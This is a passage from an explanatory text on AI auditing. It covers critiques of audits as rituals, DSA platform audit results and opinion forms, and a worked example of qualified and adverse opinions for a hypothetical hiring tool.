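ACCA quotes the UK's competition authority as saying that most people will never read an auditor's opinion. The auditor of the hiring tool should therefore put the main limits in the same sentence or paragraph as the conclusion, so that anyone who copies the conclusion is likely to copy them too. The auditor can also test the draft on a few clients, as with the usefulness test for documentation. If the clients still think that reviewers catch every mistake after reading it, the auditor needs to rewrite it.

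### Audits as rituals

Clear wording cannot fix an audit that examined the wrong thing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that this happens often. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its system of controls. The organisation responds by producing policies, sign-offs and records that suit the auditors. Eventually the audit may show that the paperwork is in order but reveal little about the work itself. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) summarises Power's view of financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

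Mökander is more hopeful. He thinks regular, transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, even if audits cannot remove every risk from AI. This trust is beneficial only if it is deserved. He also notes that safety audits can become box-ticking exercises that create a false sense of security and make accidents more likely.

There is also a practical reason to check controls. If a company has a system that reliably stops staff from deleting logs, an auditor learns more by testing that system than by looking at a few surviving logs.

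The Gujarat experiment is a stronger reply to Power. Auditors there reported far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. This suggests that bad incentives can make an audit empty and that better incentives can fix it, at least where someone can repeat the measurement.

An auditor can recognise a ritual by asking whether bad work would have changed the conclusion. Inspecting the hiring agency's training certificates would be a ritual by this standard, because careless reviewers have certificates too, but planting errors for reviewers to find would not. The consequences of a bad result also matter, since a company that can ignore every finding has little reason to improve.

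### Yearly audits of large platforms

The closest precedent for auditing vague duties on a large scale is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be independently audited every year. Some of the duties the audits cover are open-ended, such as taking effective measures against risks to public health and democratic debate.

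These audits will soon cover a major AI developer. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT must comply by the end of December, according to Rijo (2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

Auditors have to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how companies objected to this requirement during a consultation. Google argued that the field was new and lacked established rules, so auditors might interpret and apply the term inconsistently. Booking.com said that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. The Commission kept the requirement. Both companies had an interest in weakening it, but the published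 reports support part of Google's objection.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, in 2024. One duty was to let users change how a platform recommends content. EY's auditors said they compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY's auditors described checking that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG's auditors acknowledged that they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's system during the audit period.

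TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable difficulties. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe further tests. Still, if admitting limits leads to worse conclusions, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who don't disclose them.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look. The first row of the table covers all duties, and the other rows cover three of the most open-ended ones.

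| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All duties | 79% | 15% | 6% | Apparently left out |
| Identify and assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep minors safe | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

In the first round, 72% of conclusions were positive and 11% were negative. The headline percentages add up to 100 without counting the duties that auditors did not judge, so a reader who saw only those figures would see what looks like steady improvement and would not know how much the auditors had left open. Platforms did much better on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, a duty that is easy to check, with 87% of conclusions positive.

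Many of the gaps arise because auditors decline to judge a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it. An industry group that includes four large audit firms advises this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their main risk duties in the first round because of such investigations. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. Readers therefore get no independent view on the duties where they have most reason to want one. Some gaps have other causes. Auditors of the retailer Zalando, for example, cited insufficient evidence.

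Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks, which is close to the pattern Power described. For example, platforms must reassess risks before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered a new assessment.

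The rules encourage it by letting platforms propose the benchmarks for their own audits. Terzis and colleagues point out that an auditor can criticise a benchmark and still reach a conclusion of "positive with comments". Meta's auditors accepted a user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" about whether the user was a minor, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would not have counted as one.

Some auditors have been tougher. In the first round, FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on its risk duties, even though the Commission was already investigating X's compliance with them. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in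 a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites. An auditor can therefore reach a firm conclusion on an open-ended duty, although Pornhub has still not introduced the checks.

The overall opinions are even less informative than the headline percentages. One failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion does not show how many duties a platform failed. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of 19 platforms with negative reports in the first round, while KPMG's later figures imply 16, perhaps because the two classify withheld opinions differently. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms received negative overall opinions, two received favourable ones, and Facebook and Instagram received none.

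According to KPMG, every conclusion on an individual duty in X's second report was positive or positive with comments, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations. Auditors gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

### Forms of opinion

Auditors have more precise terms available. According to KPMG, 17 of the 19 first-round reports followed ISAE 3000, which uses the same forms of opinion as financial auditing. An unmodified opinion means that the company met the criteria in all material respects. If the auditor cannot say that, the right form depends on what went wrong and how far the problem spreads:

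| | The problem is material but confined | The problem is material and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a failure | Qualified opinion: the company met the criteria "except for" the stated failure | Adverse opinion: the company did not meet the criteria |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the company met the criteria "except for" possible failures in the part the auditor could not examine | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

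If the hiring agency had lost one day of logs, the auditor could give a qualified opinion that excluded that day. If the agency had lost two months of logs, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion, because the remaining month would be too little to judge the quarter.

A disclaimer means the auditor lacked the evidence to form an opinion, so it is not a mild pass. A company could try to get one by withholding damaging records, so the auditor should explain what was missing, who withheld it and why. An auditor who has already found serious failures must not use a disclaimer to hide them.

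The labels for platform audits blur these distinctions. Compact counts both qualified and adverse opinions as "negative" reports. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied and the auditor suggested improvements or commented on the benchmarks, although the label sounds like a qualified opinion.

### What the opinion should contain

Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for reports on frontier AI, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The auditor of the hiring tool needs to add a few details to this structure, each to guard against a likely misreading.

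| Part | What the auditor writes | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | We examined documentation, logs and oversight. We did not test the tool for bias or assess whether its performance metrics are suitable. | "The tool is fair." |
| Criteria and who set them | The agency, its main clients and we agreed the criteria before the quarter. The AI Act does not prescribe these numbers. | "The tool meets every legal requirement." |
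| Access refused | The agency refused no request. Nobody could explain one "service stopped" entry in the log. | "The auditor resolved every question." |
| Sample sizes | We checked 59 of 640 factual claims, 40 staged interventions and 60 planted errors. | "The auditor checked everything." |
| Disagreements | Our assessors agreed that five changes to the tool were material. One thought a sixth was too, but the adjudicator did not. | "Any auditor would have said the same." |
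| Period | 1 April to 30 June 2028. | "The tool works well today." |
| Changes that end its validity | Retraining, a new cut-off score, a redesigned review screen or the replacement of more than three reviewers. | "The opinion is good until the next one." |

If the agency had refused access to something, the auditor would say what it was and which conclusion the refusal affected. For example, the auditor might write "We did not see messages between managers and reviewers, so we cannot rule out pressure to accept recommendations", which is much more useful than "our work was subject to limitations".

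Dates matter because opinions are often old by the time anyone reads them. The 2025 audit report that X published covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. Platforms published that round of reports in late November, about five months after the period ended. The European Commission allows platforms up to three months to publish after they receive the audit report.

If the agency retrains the tool in August, a statement about the second quarter of 2028 does not become false, but clients have much less reason to apply it to the tool they are using. The auditor therefore keeps a public page showing whether each conclusion still applies to the current system. The agency must report any listed change within two working days, and the auditor then updates the page. All three conclusions also lapse on 31 December 2028, in case the tool or its use has changed in ways the list does not cover.

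Such conditions could discourage the agency from making improvements. If repairing the stop control ended the whole opinion, the agency might delay the repair until the next audit. The auditor avoids this by linking each change to the conclusions it affects. After the repair, the auditor can stage a few more stops and issue a new conclusion on the logs without retesting the reviewers.

### The opinion on the hiring tool

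The auditor gives a separate conclusion with reasonable assurance on each duty, and places the main limits beside it:

> **Technical documentation: qualified.** In our opinion, the agency met the criterion for the quarter except for two material changes it did not document. It retrained the tool in the sixth week and raised the cut-off score from 60 to 65 in the tenth. All 59 factual claims in our random sample were true. The file also contains 90 statements too vague to check.

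> **Our opinion on the event logs is qualified.** In our opinion, the logs met the criterion except for uses of the stop control. An outsider reconstructed none of the three staged stops but all 37 other staged interventions. At least one real stop had the same gap. Our staged events were not a random sample, so the logs may have other gaps that we did not find.

> **Human oversight: adverse.** In our opinion, the agency did not meet the criterion. Reviewers caught 42 of 60 planted errors (70%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. To meet the criterion, the lower end of that interval had to be at least 60%. Missing the criterion does not show that the true rate is below 60%. Reviewers caught only two of ten errors about foreign qualifications, and they overturned 10% of sound recommendations.

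A qualified opinion still reports a failure. The agency failed the documentation and log criteria, but the auditor can say exactly where, and clients can still use the rest of the results. An adverse opinion would have been right if the auditor had found undocumented changes throughout the quarter, or several kinds of intervention that nobody could reconstruct.

A disclaimer would not suit the oversight result, even if the agency argues that a larger test could have shown that reviewers met the minimum. The auditor obtained all the evidence that the parties had planned for, and it did not meet the criterion. A qualified opinion would not work either, because the criterion is a single overall rate, so the agency cannot have met only part of it.

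### What a "compliant" seal would have hidden

Many clients would prefer a simple seal on the agency's website. A certifier that checked only whether things existed and had the right form could easily have awarded one, because the agency has a technical file, its logs are complete by date and unaltered, and every recommendation waits for a trained reviewer.

A hospital that recruits nurses from abroad would not have learned from the seal how often reviewers missed errors about foreign qualifications. An employer that got fewer candidates in June would not have known that the agency had raised the cut-off score. An applicant affected by a fault would not have known that the agency might be unable to find out who had stopped the tool or which applications were waiting.

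A verdict of "non-compliant" would also have hidden useful facts. Reviewers caught nearly all the planted errors about missing licences, and the outsider could reconstruct every overturned recommendation in the test. A client that hires only drivers might reasonably keep using the agency, while the hospital could insist on a second check of every foreign qualification.

The agency will be tempted to turn the opinion into a seal of approval by advertising that "an independent auditor found all sampled claims to be true". The auditor therefore allows it to publish the three conclusions only together and in full, with a link to the page that shows whether they still apply.
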